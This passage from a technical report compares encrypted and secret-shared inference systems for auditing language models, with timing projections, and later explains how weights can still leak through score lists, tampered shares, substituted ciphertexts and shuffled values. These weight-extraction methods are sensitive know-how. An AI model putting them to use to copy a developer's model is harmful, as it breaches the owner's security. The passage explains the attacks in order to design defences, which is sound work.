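where $c$ and $R$ are fixed numbers, and it normalises with a fixed scale instead of each token's own. Normalisation then needs no messages at all, but the model needs retraining for each task. On a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, EncFormer scored 70.0%, compared with 72.6% for the original BERT. BumbleBee keeps the trained weights and scored 70.0% with and without the protocol on the same test. (The two teams started from different copies of BERT.) For an audit of a deployed model, that matters more than EncFormer's shorter times.

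### How far the timings can be trusted

EncFormer's lead over BumbleBee is also less certain than it appears in the table. Zhu and colleagues took the times of earlier systems from other papers, and their times for BumbleBee are higher than those Lu and colleagues published. For GPT-2 with 64 tokens on the local network, they list 2.9 minutes for BumbleBee and 1.6 for EncFormer. Lu and colleagues report 1.48 minutes for BumbleBee with the same model and prompt length, and they used ordinary processors, while EncFormer ran on an A100 GPU. EncFormer's network times are calculated from measured computing time, traffic and rounds. Its traffic column leaves out the conversions, which would add about 10%.

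The comparison between BOLT and BumbleBee is firmer, because Lu and colleagues ran both on the same machines. BumbleBee was about 3.5 times as fast on both networks. Das and colleagues still do not classify the two as directly comparable, because BOLT's paper does not specify whether its reported figures are averaged over a batch, and BumbleBee's gives rounds only for individual components. Chen, Lu and colleagues re-benchmarked representative systems under standard configurations, including long-distance networks, and checked whether earlier results could be reproduced. Their guideline for choosing a protocol therefore draws on new measurements as well as the originally reported results.

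Whether hybrids are faster than encryption alone depends heavily on the software. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt EncFormer on the encryption library they used for THOR and Powerformer. It processed BERT-base in 180 seconds on the local network, compared with 344 for Powerformer and 623 for THOR, of which bootstrapping took 338. But that library took 18 times as long to multiply two ciphertexts as the one used for EncFormer's main results. A faster GPU implementation of THOR's method by You and colleagues took only about a fifth of EncFormer's best time on the same type of GPU. Faster code would help EncFormer too, but sending its 2.2 GB of data at 1 gigabit per second would still take about 18 seconds.

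### Running a seven-billion-weight model

Lu and colleagues also ran LLaMA-7B with BumbleBee, on two cloud machines with 64 virtual processors each. With an eight-token prompt, generating one token took 478 seconds (7.96 minutes) and 6.27 GB of traffic on the local network. Das and colleagues report 832 seconds and 5.6 GB for BumbleBee at this size. The figures in the published BumbleBee paper are more reliable, so projections to larger models that start from 832 seconds will be about 75% too high.

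Multiplying by the weight matrices took 316 of the 478 seconds. SiLU took only 17 seconds but accounted for about a third of the traffic, so a faster processor and a faster network would speed up different parts of the run. Like PUMA, BumbleBee looks up the embeddings within the protocol.

PUMA took 200 seconds for the same task, with three operators, more processors and a faster network. The slowdown from removing the third operator therefore seems tolerable, though the difference in hardware makes its exact size unclear. At BumbleBee's speed, producing a one-token answer to each of 300 eight-token questions would take about 40 hours and 1.9 terabytes of traffic. Realistic questions are longer, and Lu and colleagues did not time LLaMA-7B on them.

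Long prompts are a particular problem because the number of attention scores grows with the square of the prompt's length. FESC avoids attention by using Mamba-2, a network whose computation grows in proportion to the length. With FESC, a 12-layer model processed 2,048 tokens in 77.3 minutes on one A100. FESC is of little use to an auditor who has to examine a transformer that the developer has already built.

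## Generating text at the scale of current models

The timings so far are mostly for a single forward pass. That is enough for a multiple-choice question, because the auditor only compares the model's scores for the possible answers. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model can explain a dangerous procedure needs written answers, and a 200-token answer takes 200 passes. Each pass depends on the previous pass's token, so extra machines can speed up each pass but cannot run the passes in parallel.

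### Keeping the cache encrypted

Ordinary systems avoid most of the work by caching the keys and values of earlier tokens (the rows of $K$ and $V$ in the attention formula), which stay the same when the model adds a token. Each pass after the prefill then handles a single token and computes only one new row each of $K$ and $V$. The cache depends on the question, so it must stay hidden from the developer, and it grows with every token.

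Encrypted matrix methods designed for prefill are inefficient for generating one token at a time. One token's vector in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, but a CKKS ciphertext holds 32,768, so seven-eighths of the slots would be empty. *Cachemir* fills them with seven more copies of the vector. Each multiplication then covers eight of the weight matrix's diagonals, so a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix needs 512 multiplications instead of at least 4,096. It also needs 52 rotations. With zeros in the spare slots it would need 252, because a rotation would move zeros into the end of the vector instead of the numbers from its front.

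The copies are interleaved, so that copies of the same number are side by side. The cached keys use the same layout, so one multiplication can compare the new token with eight earlier ones. A small example has eight slots, a query $q=(1,2,0,1)$ and the keys of two earlier tokens, $k_0=(2,1,3,0)$ and $k_1=(0,1,1,3)$.

| Step | Slots |
|---|---|
| Query, two copies | 1, 1, 2, 2, 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Keys, interleaved | 2, 0, 1, 1, 3, 1, 0, 3 |
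| Product | 2, 0, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 3 |
| Sum of every second slot | 4, 5, 4, 5, 4, 5, 4, 5 |

The last step takes two rotations, by four places and by two, each followed by an addition. This gives the two attention scores, 4 and 5. To store a new token's key, the server shifts its numbers into the next free places and adds them to the last ciphertext, so it never has to repack the cache. For 1,024 tokens, the encrypted cache takes about 17 GB, compared with about 0.5 GB for the same numbers in a 16-bit format.

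The cache saves the most time. For a text that grows from 64 to 512 tokens, *Cachemir* estimates that one layer of Llama-3-8B would take 23,332 seconds per token on a server processor with MOAI's method and no cache. A simple cache reduces this to 823 seconds. Filling the empty slots then reduces it to 523 seconds, and placing the bootstraps better reduces it to 478. Running the same work on one A100 takes 3.02 seconds, or about 97 seconds per token for all 32 layers.

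That total is a sum of timings for separate modules, not the measured time of a complete run. The encoded weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, far more than the A100's 80 GB, so a complete run would have to keep loading them, and the module timings may not include the loading time.

### Mixing two encryption schemes

*ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding et al., 2026) attributes more than 70% of Cachemir's decoding time to non-linear functions. It moves some of these functions to TFHE, a homomorphic scheme that encrypts one number at a time. TFHE's bootstrapping can apply any lookup table to the number while refreshing the ciphertext, which avoids the long polynomials that CKKS needs.

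Neither CKKS nor TFHE is best for every operation. Softmax over 1,024 tokens of context, for example, needs 1,024 exponentials but only one reciprocal, that of their sum. CKKS can compute all the exponentials together, but the reciprocal needs many multiplications and bootstraps because the sum varies widely. TFHE computes the single reciprocal quickly but is slow on the exponentials. Yu and colleagues measured 44.1 seconds with CKKS alone, 57.9 with TFHE alone, and 22.2 with the exponentials in CKKS and the reciprocal in TFHE.

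A single table is too coarse for the reciprocal. Suppose a table for $1/x$ has four equal intervals between 0.1 and 2. Its first entry is 2.963, the value at the middle of the first interval, but the correct value at 0.1 is 10. ROSETTA uses narrower intervals where the curve is steep and approximates the curve with a straight line within each interval. An earlier hybrid, PEGASUS, more than doubled perplexity on average, according to Yu and colleagues, while ROSETTA raised it by 1.4%.

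The ROSETTA paper reports that its system generates text 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast as Cachemir. But its figure of 44.1 seconds for a CKKS softmax is far longer than the 3.02 seconds that Cachemir's GPU version takes for an entire layer. The comparison therefore seems to use CPUs, and the gain on GPUs could be different.

CryptoGen, also from 2026, combines homomorphic encryption with secret sharing. Das and colleagues call it one of the first systems to manage an encrypted cache during generation. As with other hybrids, a slow network would delay every token.

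### Choosing the next token

Each pass ends with a score for every token in the vocabulary, which contains 32,000 tokens in Llama-2. Finding the highest score under CKKS would take a 15-stage tournament of comparisons, each requiring a high-degree polynomial. The result would be an encrypted list of zeros with a single 1 for the chosen token, which the developer would multiply by the embedding table to start the next pass. If errors turn the 1 into 0.9 and one of the zeros into 0.1, the next pass starts from a mixture of two tokens. Chatbots often choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, which is even harder under encryption. Park and colleagues leave this step out of their system and point to separate work on it.

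The auditor can avoid the problem by choosing the token itself. After each pass, the developer returns the encrypted scores, and the auditor decrypts them, picks a token and sends back its encrypted embedding. This takes only one exchange per token, and the new embedding arrives without errors from the previous pass. But the auditor has to stay online and have a copy of the embedding table. It also sees the full list of scores, which reveals more about the weights than the text alone would.

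Stopping generation also leaks a little information. The developer cannot see the token that ends the answer, so the auditor has to tell it when to stop. This tells the developer the answer's length, which may be enough to distinguish a short refusal from a page of instructions. The auditor can prevent this by requesting the same number of tokens for every question, though this wastes some passes.

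### How long a written answer takes

The table estimates the time for a 200-token answer, assuming that the time per token stays constant.

| System | Hardware | Hidden part of the text | Each later token | 200-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA, LLaMA-7B | Three processor servers | All, with an eight-token prompt | 164 s | 9.1 hours |
| *Cachemir*, Llama-3-8B | One A100 | All, up to 512 tokens | 97 s | 5.4 hours |
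| Park and colleagues, paper, Llama-2-7B | Eight RTX 4090s | Last 128 prompt tokens and the answer | 33 s | 1.8 hours |
| Park and colleagues, slides | Eight RTX 5090s | Last 128 prompt tokens and the answer | 1 s | 3.6 minutes |

The slides report 15 seconds for the first token and 1 second for each later one, which would make generating written answers practical, but these figures need confirmation. In Park and colleagues' paper, the corresponding times come from measuring one layer and multiplying by 32. From the paper to the slides, the time for the first token fell by a factor of less than six and the time for later tokens by a factor of 33, and the slides give no breakdown that would explain the difference. It is also unclear which model the slides' figures are for, since the title names Llama-2-7B and another slide is headed Llama-3-8B.

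These tests encrypted only 128 prompt tokens. Park and colleagues argue that encrypting everything is impractical, and suggest leaving earlier conversation, retrieved documents and chains of thought unencrypted. An auditor could do this with standard instructions, but not with a chain of thought, because reasoning about a secret question would reveal it. Generating 10,000 tokens of encrypted reasoning for one question would take about 2.8 hours at 1 second per token, or 11 days at Cachemir's speed.

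### Hiding the choice of expert

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has a set of smaller feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of a single block. A small network called a router sends each token to a few experts, so the model uses only a fraction of its weights for each token.

This saving is hard to keep in a private protocol, because the choice of expert depends on the token. A developer that saw which experts a question activated could learn something about its subject. With encrypted or shared choices, the simplest safe method is to run every expert and multiply each result by a hidden 1 or 0:

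$$y=\sum_i b_i\,(W_i x).$$

If every expert runs for each token, a mixture-of-experts model loses the efficiency it was designed for. The largest model tested with CryptoMoE (2025) has 16.4 billion weights, of which about 2.8 billion are active for each token, according to Das and colleagues. Running all its experts would use nearly six times as many weights as ordinary inference.

SecMoE (2026) takes an approach that its subtitle calls "select-then-compute". In a simple version of this idea, the parties first combine the experts' weights, using the same hidden bits, and then do a single multiplication:

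$$y=\Big(\sum_i b_i W_i\Big)x.$$

This replaces many matrix products with one, although the selection still has to touch every expert's weights.

CryptoMoE instead relies on balanced routing. Suppose 128 tokens each go to six of 64 experts, making 768 assignments, or an average of 12 per expert. If every expert always processes exactly 12 tokens, with dummy tokens filling any gaps, an observer learns nothing from the number each one handles. But if 20 tokens are routed to the same expert, a strict quota means eight must be dropped or sent elsewhere, which changes the model's computation. The auditor would want to know how often that happens on questions like its own, since tokens from questions about one specialised subject may be routed to the same few experts.

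Balancing also works less well during generation. For each new token, an expert receives either one token or none, so a quota that hides which experts were chosen requires running all of them. The auditor would need to generate answers to many questions together to regain the savings in computation.

### Comparing 62 systems

It is hard to tell from published results how quickly the field is progressing. Das and colleagues surveyed 1,891 pairs of systems and found only one pair that was directly comparable. To qualify, two systems had to protect the same things, trust the same parties, run similar models, preserve the model to the same degree, include the same overheads in their measurements, treat batching alike, use similar networks and be reported in enough detail.

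Only 395 pairs ran similar workloads. Of these, 277 were equally faithful to the original model, and 58 also matched in their trust assumptions, protected data and what they counted in their totals. The only pair that passed every test was NEXUS and Euston, a 2026 system whose team had reimplemented NEXUS. Even these two teams disagree about whether the client's preparation time counts towards the total.

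Missing information explains only part of this. When Das and colleagues treated every unknown as a match, the number of comparable pairs rose to 93, still under 5% of the total. Their classifications also involve judgement. When a language model independently extracted the same facts, its values matched the recorded ones 70% of the time. After checking the disagreements, the team corrected 40 of 992 entries. So few corrections are unlikely to overturn the main result.

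The survey also found cryptographic improvements in 49 of the 62 papers, but changes to the model, the hardware or the accounting always contributed to the reported speed-up as well. An auditor should therefore be wary of multiplying one paper's speed-up by another's.

The largest model run with conventional protection grew from 0.34 billion weights in 2022 to 7 billion in 2023, and SIGMA then reached the current maximum of 13 billion. Das and colleagues exclude CryptoMoE's larger model from this trend because most of its weights are inactive for any given token. They also exclude a 70-billion-weight model run by FLUTE (2026), which encrypts only part of the transformer. Public models passed a trillion weights by 2025, nearly 80 times the size of SIGMA's.

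### Projections for larger models

To estimate what larger models would take, Das and colleagues collected 256 measurements from 20 systems. Where a paper reported several model sizes, they fitted a curve of the form

$$\text{cost}\propto P^{\beta},$$

where $P$ is the number of weights. With $\beta=1$, doubling the model doubles the cost. Where a paper reported only one large model, they chose the exponent from the structure of the computation. The table gives their main results, with memory and traffic left out except for SIGMA's keys.

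| Based on | Published time | 70 billion weights | 405 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, without key generation | 38 s at 13B | 115 s, with 1.4 TB of keys | 384 s, with 4.9 TB of keys |
| PUMA | 164 s at 7B | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee | 832 s at 7B | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| NEXUS, batch of 32 | 52 s at 8B | 7.6 minutes | 44 minutes |
| NEXUS, one question | 28 minutes at 8B | 4 hours | 23 hours |

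These times cover different kinds of work, although the survey presents them as times per generated token. PUMA's figure is for the second token of an answer. SIGMA's is for a full pass over 128 tokens, so it overstates the time a later token would take with a cache. BumbleBee's estimate for 70 billion weights would fall to about 1.3 hours if it were scaled from the published 478 seconds.

SIGMA's curve is based on the most data. A fit to its three smaller models predicted the time at 13 billion weights to within 7.7% and the key size to within 5.3%. But that tested extrapolation only from 7 to 13 billion weights, and a model with 405 billion weights is 31 times the size of the largest one measured.

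We can also check the size of the keys by counting SiLU evaluations, since the keys are mostly used for the non-linear functions. Llama-2-70B has about 6.5 times as many SiLU evaluations per token as Llama-2-7B. If the keys grow at the same rate, the 255 GB for Llama-2-7B becomes about 1.7 TB for Llama-2-70B, which is somewhat more than the survey's 1.4 TB but close enough for planning.

The traffic estimates are less consistent. PUMA's estimate grows in proportion to the number of weights, from 2.1 GB per token to 21 GB, while BumbleBee's grows with the square root of that number, from 5.6 GB to 18 GB. Both systems mostly send activations, so a factor of about 6.5 would be reasonable for each. This would lower PUMA's estimate to 14 GB and double BumbleBee's to 36 GB.

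### Three limits, and how firm they are

Das and colleagues conclude that private inference faces three physical limits. The first is preprocessing, because sending 1.4 TB of keys over SIGMA's 9.4-gigabit link would take about 20 minutes, ten times as long as the online computation. This limit applies only to systems with a dealer, but it recurs with every pass.

Bandwidth is the second limit. Projected traffic for a 70-billion-weight model is 18 to 58 GB per token, which takes 24 to 77 minutes to send at 100 megabits per second, however fast the computers are. At 10 gigabits per second, this falls to 14 to 46 seconds. Two organisations in the same city could probably arrange such a link for an audit, so this limit depends a good deal on where the machines are.

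Newer systems have largely overturned the third conclusion, that homomorphic encryption reaches reasonable speeds only when it processes many questions together. That conclusion rests on NEXUS. The next table scales up some of these newer systems in proportion to the number of weights. All times are for one question without batching.

| Starting point | Task | Time at 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
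| NEXUS, four A100s | One token | 28 min | 4 hours | 23 hours |
| *Cachemir*, one A100 | One later token | 97 s | 14 min | 1.4 hours |
| Park and colleagues, slides, eight RTX 5090s | One later token | 1 s | about 10 s | about 1 min |
| Fan and colleagues, one H100 | 128-token prefill | 366 s | 53 min | 5.2 hours |
| TurboFHE, eight H100s | 128-token prefill | 25 s | 3.7 min | 21 min |

Cachemir's estimate for one token is about 17 times lower than the one based on NEXUS, with a quarter as many GPUs. The survey lists Cachemir among recent developments but does not use it for the projection, so by mid-2026 the projection for homomorphic encryption was already too pessimistic by at least a factor of ten.

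These newer estimates also have weaknesses. Cerium's encoded weights for Llama-3-8B take 982 GB after compression, so at the same rate a 70-billion-weight model would need about 8.6 TB and a 405-billion-weight model about 50 TB. No group has shown that it can feed that much data to GPUs without slowing them down. Larger models may also have larger outliers, which would require longer polynomials. But the amount of bootstrapping should grow more slowly than the table assumes, because the number of activations grows more slowly than the number of weights.

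### Overhead compared with ordinary inference

The comparison with the 10,000-fold slowdown that Al Badawi and colleagues reported depends on whether we measure these systems by elapsed time, which is how long the auditor waits, or by GPU-seconds (elapsed time multiplied by the number of GPUs). Most of the bill depends on GPU-seconds.

For prefill, the baseline is again Cerium's 0.03 seconds on one H100. For later tokens, we can estimate the ordinary time from the speed of the GPU's memory, because each token requires reading all 16 GB of weights. This takes at least 8 milliseconds on an A100 and 9 on an RTX 5090.

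| System | Task | Ratio in elapsed time | Ratio in GPU-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, one H100 | Prefill | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| TurboFHE, one H100 | Prefill | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| TurboFHE, eight H100s | Prefill | 800 | 7,000 |
| *Cachemir*, one A100 | One later token | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Park and colleagues, slides, eight RTX 5090s | One later token | 110 | 900 |

A factor of 10,000 therefore describes several systems fairly well, but the fastest prefill result, on a single GPU, is three times better. If the slides' figures are correct, generation is better by another factor of three or more. TurboFHE's two rows show that adding GPUs reduces the running time but raises the total cost.

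The ratios would be less favourable against a commercial service, which reads the weights once for many customers' tokens and so uses far fewer GPU-seconds per token than a GPU working on one answer. An encrypted system can also batch questions, but its large ciphertexts leave less room to do so. Enclaves avoid most of the overhead because the processor decrypts the data inside its protected area and computes on ordinary numbers.

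### Dedicated chips

A chip designed for CKKS could do polynomial arithmetic directly instead of adapting a GPU's general-purpose units to it. Researchers have tested many such designs only in simulation, where the results depend on the clock speed and memory bandwidth they assume. Measurements on a manufactured chip are better evidence, but the speed of a single operation doesn't determine the speed of a whole model. In *Cachemir*, bootstrapping takes 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds per layer, so a chip that made only bootstrapping 100 times as fast would make generation 2.4 times as fast.

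The baseline used to measure a chip's speedup matters as much. Cachemir's GPU version, running on an A100, is 158 times as fast as its version for a 192-thread server processor. A chip that runs the same program 1,000 times as fast as that processor would therefore be only about six times as fast as the A100.

A chip ten times as fast as an A100 at everything would cut Cachemir's projected 14 minutes per token for a 70-billion-weight model to 1.4 minutes, provided data also reached it ten times as fast. Loading Cerium's 982 GB of encoded weights takes about 15 seconds over a typical link of 64 GB per second between main memory and an accelerator card, so faster arithmetic alone could make its 370-second prefill at most about 24 times as fast. To go further, the chip would need enough memory to hold all the encoded weights or a way to produce them itself from the original 16 GB.

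## How the weights can still leak

A secure protocol hides everything except its output, but the output depends on the weights, so it reveals something about them. An auditor who collects enough answers can use them to train an imitation of the model, even if the protocol uses encryption. If the answers include the model's scores, the auditor can also calculate some of the weights almost exactly.

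### Reading weights from scores

In its last step, a language model multiplies a hidden vector by a weight matrix $W$ to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The vector has $h$ entries, far fewer than the number of tokens. In Llama-3-8B, $h$ is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens.

Take a model with four tokens and $h=2$, where

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

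Three prompts produce these values:

| Hidden vector (secret) | Scores the auditor sees |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| 5, 5 | 5, 5, 10, 5 |

The third list of scores is twice the first plus the second. Every later list will also be a combination of the first two, which tells the auditor that $h$ is 2. Putting the first two lists side by side gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\\3&4\\0&5\end{pmatrix}=W\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

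The auditor now has $W$ multiplied by an unknown 2-by-2 matrix. The auditor cannot work out that matrix from the scores alone, because a model with a different $W$, and hidden vectors changed to match, would give the same scores.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) used this method on OpenAI's commercial models, with the company's permission. The interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but customers could add a bias to any token's score. The researchers used this bias to push a few tokens at a time into the top five, which let them reconstruct complete lists of scores. They recovered the final matrices of two small models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only $h$ and estimated that recovering the matrices would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI and Google then changed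 their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

The final matrix holds about half a billion of Llama-3-8B's eight billion weights, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers. A developer would still want to keep the matrix secret, and an encrypted audit could make it easier to steal than it was from OpenAI. When the auditor decrypts the scores after each pass and picks the next token itself, it gets all 128,256 scores directly. Just over 4,096 of these score lists are enough for the attack, and 21 answers of 200 tokens would supply them, though CKKS errors would make the result slightly less accurate. The developer also cannot screen for suspicious prompts, one of the defences that Carlini and colleagues suggest, because the prompts are encrypted.

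### Returning less

The simplest defence is to give the auditor less output. If a multiple-choice test returns only a list of four scores per question, for A, B, C and D, the lists span at most four dimensions however many questions the auditor asks, so they cannot reveal $h$. The table shows the most information that 300 such questions could give the auditor, assuming 16-bit scores and Llama-3-8B's vocabulary.

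| What the auditor receives | Upper limit for 300 questions |
|---|---|
| All scores | 616 million bits |
| Scores for four options | 19,200 bits |
| The likeliest token | 5,100 bits |
| Right or wrong for each question | 300 bits |
| Total number right | About 8 bits |

Llama-3-8B's weights take up about 128 billion bits, so no attack could recover more than a tiny fraction of them from grades or a total. Written answers reveal more. 300 answers of 200 tokens each contain up to about a million bits, and the auditor could use the answers to train a model to imitate this one.

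Parties computing on shares can count the model's correct answers fairly easily. For each question, they compare the model's chosen option with the auditor's secret answer key to get shares of a 1 or 0. They then add up their shares without communicating and open only the sum. Under CKKS, finding the highest-scoring option takes high-degree polynomials, so a developer-hosted test is more likely to return the scores for all four options.

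With only a total, the auditor can't tell a wrong answer from a garbled one or notice that a question was badly worded. It could look for such problems beforehand in a trial with public questions and full answers. The parties should also agree in advance how many totals the auditor can request, because an auditor that can request a total for any set of questions could find each grade by adding one question to the set at a time.

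### An auditor that breaks the protocol

Restricting the output protects the weights only if the auditor cannot tamper with the computation. In a semi-honest protocol, the auditor can add any number to its share of a hidden value, which changes the value by the same amount.

Suppose the hidden vector in the small example is $(1,2)$, and the auditor adds 1 to its share of the first entry. The scores change from $(1,2,3,0)$ to $(2,2,4,2)$. The difference, $(1,0,1,2)$, is the first column of $W$, with no unknown matrix left over. An auditor who sees all the scores could recover the whole final matrix this way in $h+1$ runs.

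If the protocol reveals only the chosen token, an auditor who cheats can instead add numbers to its shares of the scores, which has the same effect as the bias option in OpenAI's interface. Carlini and colleagues needed about 3.7 queries per score when they could see tokens but no probabilities. At that rate, extracting Llama-3-8B's final matrix would take about 1.9 billion queries, or 60 years at one query per second. Returning only tokens therefore helps even against a cheating auditor.

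The 2021 paper *Muse* showed that a malicious client could extract the weights of image classifiers from several semi-honest protocols, and introduced a two-party protocol designed to resist such clients. SEEK, an attack published in 2022, recovered approximate weights from a classifier with 11.7 million of them. *Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that SEEK took about 500 million queries, or just under 50 per weight. At that rate, a model with seven billion weights would take up to 350 billion queries, which is infeasible at current speeds. But a developer can't assume that future attacks will need as many. Only four of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed are designed to withstand malicious parties. These protocols attach checks to the shares so that the other party detects any change.

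In the developer-hosted arrangement, the auditor never handles intermediate values, but if it encrypts its own embedding vectors, it can send vectors that do not correspond to any token. Many older extraction attacks rely on tiny changes to the input, and Carlini and colleagues list the need to enter whole tokens as one reason these attacks fail on language models. Encrypted embeddings would remove that obstacle, but the model's size, attention and normalisation would still be obstacles.

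### Passing off weights as answers

When someone other than the developer computes on encrypted weights, the developer usually has to help decrypt the answer without seeing it. *SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) describes how a dishonest server could exploit this. The client encrypts its data, the developer encrypts the weights, and a third-party server computes on both. Decrypting the result requires both the client's key and the developer's. The server can return a ciphertext containing weights instead of the result, and the developer will help the client decrypt it because it looks the same as normal operation.

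The attack requires the server and the client to collude, but in an auditor-hosted test the auditor plays both roles and could carry it out alone. A full CKKS ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers, so 300 decryptions could reveal almost ten million weights, or about 0.1% of Llama-3-8B. The developer could reduce this leak by capping the number of decryptions and, before helping to decrypt each ciphertext, multiplying by zero all the numbers in it except the few that should contain the answer.

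Sperling and Kulkarni propose a check that detects the substitution. The model's owner hides random test values in some slots, along with a random function to apply to them. It shuffles the slots so that the server cannot tell which ones are tests. The client first decrypts only the test results, masked by random factors, and sends back a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of them. The owner helps decrypt the real answer only if the hash is correct. For a model with about 32,000 weights, the check reduced the space for data by 0.2%, and its reported chance of failure was about 1.5 in $10^{28}$.

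If the tests occupy only 0.2% of the slots, a server that replaces a single slot each time could do so about 500 times on average before being caught, learning only a few hundred weights. A bigger obstacle to using the tests is that a transformer combines values from many slots, so its packing would need to be redesigned to keep the test values separate.

### Errors that depend on the weights

Even an honest CKKS computation can leak the weights through its errors, because multiplying a ciphertext by a weight also multiplies its error, as in BumbleBee. A whole transformer mixes errors from thousands of operations, which makes its weights harder to recover than they would be from a single product, but does not prove that the errors hide them. By default, CKKS does not provide circuit privacy, the guarantee that a returned ciphertext reveals nothing about the computation except its result.

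The usual remedy is noise flooding, which combines large random noise with re-randomisation, as BumbleBee does. Suppose one possible weight would lead to an error of 3 and another to an error of 6. If the developer adds a random whole number from 0 to 999, the total error lies between 3 and 1,002 for the first weight and between 6 and 1,005 for the second. The auditor can tell the two weights apart only when the total is 3 to 5 or 1,003 to 1,005, which happens 0.3% of the time. Reducing this to about one in a trillion requires noise about a trillion times as large as the error, or 40 extra bits.

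CKKS leaves the noise in the answer after decryption, whereas an exact encryption scheme removes it. The developer therefore has to run the computation with about 40 more bits of precision from the start. Scaling up the answer before decryption does not help, because it scales up the original error too. If each of the 28 levels in *Cachemir* needed 40 more bits, its 1,763-bit modulus would grow by 1,120 bits, which would require longer polynomials or more frequent bootstrapping. Less noise would take less computation, but the auditor would learn a little more from every number it receives.

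In an auditor-hosted test, the decryption key is also at risk. The cryptographers Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed in 2021 that anyone who sees both a CKKS ciphertext and its exact decrypted value can solve for the key. In the earlier CKKS example, the ciphertext (412,345, 113,736) decrypted to 151, which gives the equation

$$412{,}345\cdot s=151-113{,}736 \pmod{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

The key, $s=7$, is the only small solution. An auditor who had the key could decrypt every weight it had received, so the developer must flood each answer with noise before releasing it.

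### Computing on shuffled values

All these leaks occur in systems that try to keep every intermediate value secret. Other systems reveal some of these values to run faster. *PermLLM* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) computes matrix products on secret shares but lets the user compute the non-linear functions on ordinary numbers in shuffled order. Shuffling doesn't change the results, because activation functions such as SiLU act on each number separately and softmax gives each number the same fraction in any order. The two parties can therefore put the results back in order as shares. A third party prepares the random material in advance.

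PermLLM ran ChatGLM-6B, which has about six billion weights, at around 3 seconds per token over a 1-gigabit-per-second network with a 10-millisecond round trip. PUMA needed 164 seconds for a later token of a slightly larger model, on a faster network. Zheng and colleagues also noticed that repeated lists of scores would reveal the final matrix, which in ChatGLM-6B is also the embedding table, so PermLLM shuffles the scores too. The user picks a position in the shuffled list and looks up the real token through an encrypted query, without revealing the position to the developer.

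Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling does not give the mathematical guarantee that secret sharing does. They argue it is secure in practice because thousands of values have too many possible orders for anyone to guess the right one. Even 100 values have more than $10^{157}$ orders.

Li found that an attacker can match two lists without guessing if they contain nearly the same values in different orders, such as $(0.31,-1.20,2.05)$ and $(2.06,0.30,-1.21)$. The attacker pairs each number with the closest one in the other list. Li obtained such lists by repeating the same prompt, since many truncation protocols add a tiny random error each time. With enough matched lists, the attacker can set up a system of equations and solve for the weights. The recovered rows and columns are in an unknown order, but the model still works if the order is consistent across layers.

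The stolen models were usable but worse than the originals until Li and colleagues briefly fine-tuned them. The stolen copy of GPT-2 had a perplexity of 47.92, compared with 21.11 for the original, but fine-tuning for at most six minutes lowered it to 21.15. For Pythia-70m, fine-tuning lowered the copy's perplexity from 44.46 to 32.43, close to the original's 31.81.

This attack follows the protocol's rules, so even a semi-honest auditor could carry it out. Li tested it only on small models and expects the recovered weights to become less accurate as models grow. The number of queries is manageable. Li used about 16 for each entry in the model's longest internal vector, which for Llama-2-7B would mean about 176,000 queries, or six days at PermLLM's speed. That is only about three times the 60,000 passes needed for a legitimate audit with 300 written answers of 200 tokens, so it would be hard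 to set a query limit that allowed the audit but reliably prevented the attack.

Kim and Lee attacked a different design, SAFHIRE, in which the developer multiplies the client's encrypted data by the weights and returns shuffled results with a little noise. The noise must be less than half a rounding step for the client to read the results correctly, so an attacker can remove it by rounding. Kim and Lee recovered the exact values in every column of weights, though not their order within the column, for all 21 layers of a small image classifier. This took 5,712 queries, and reshuffling before each query did not prevent it. In simulations, the attack also worked on an image transformer with 86 million weights.

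With 100 times as much noise, Kim and Lee could still tell which of 20 similar models they were querying. With 1,000 times as much, they no longer could, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 59.0%. They exclude PermLLM from their result because, they say, it shuffles the order of the tokens, although Zheng and colleagues also describe shuffling the numbers within each token's vector. Under either description, Li's attack targets the kind of shuffling that PermLLM uses.

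Shuffling may not protect the auditor's questions either. Kim and Lee cite 2025 work in which Thomas and colleagues recovered users' tokens from PermLLM and two other shuffling schemes. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) reports recovering all the tokens from key-value caches protected by the KV-Cloak scheme, including caches from a running model.

### Shuffling the weights

STIP applies the shuffle to the model itself. In *Secure Transformer Inference Protocol* (2023), the developer reorders the rows and columns of the weight matrices, sends the shuffled matrices to a cloud company, and gives each registered user the order to use for inputs and outputs. The cloud company runs the shuffled model like any other, with almost no slowdown. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, who developed STIP further, report a latency of 31.7 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B. In a three-month online test on their own 70-billion-weight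 model, STIP added 12% to the response time.

Kim and Lee's attack does not apply to STIP, because users see only the final output. But the cloud company has a complete set of shuffled weights, which work as well as the originals for anyone who knows the input and output orders. An auditor that both hosted and used the model would know those orders, so it would have a working copy of the model. A third-party host would need to get the orders from only one user.

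Yuan and colleagues address this by adding an enclave, which they say resists attempts to extract or fine-tune the model. They also report that STIP withstood various attacks in their tests and that nobody reported a privacy incident during the online test. The absence of reports is weak evidence, because a model can be copied without leaving a trace. The enclave also requires trusting the chip's maker, which cryptography was supposed to make unnecessary.

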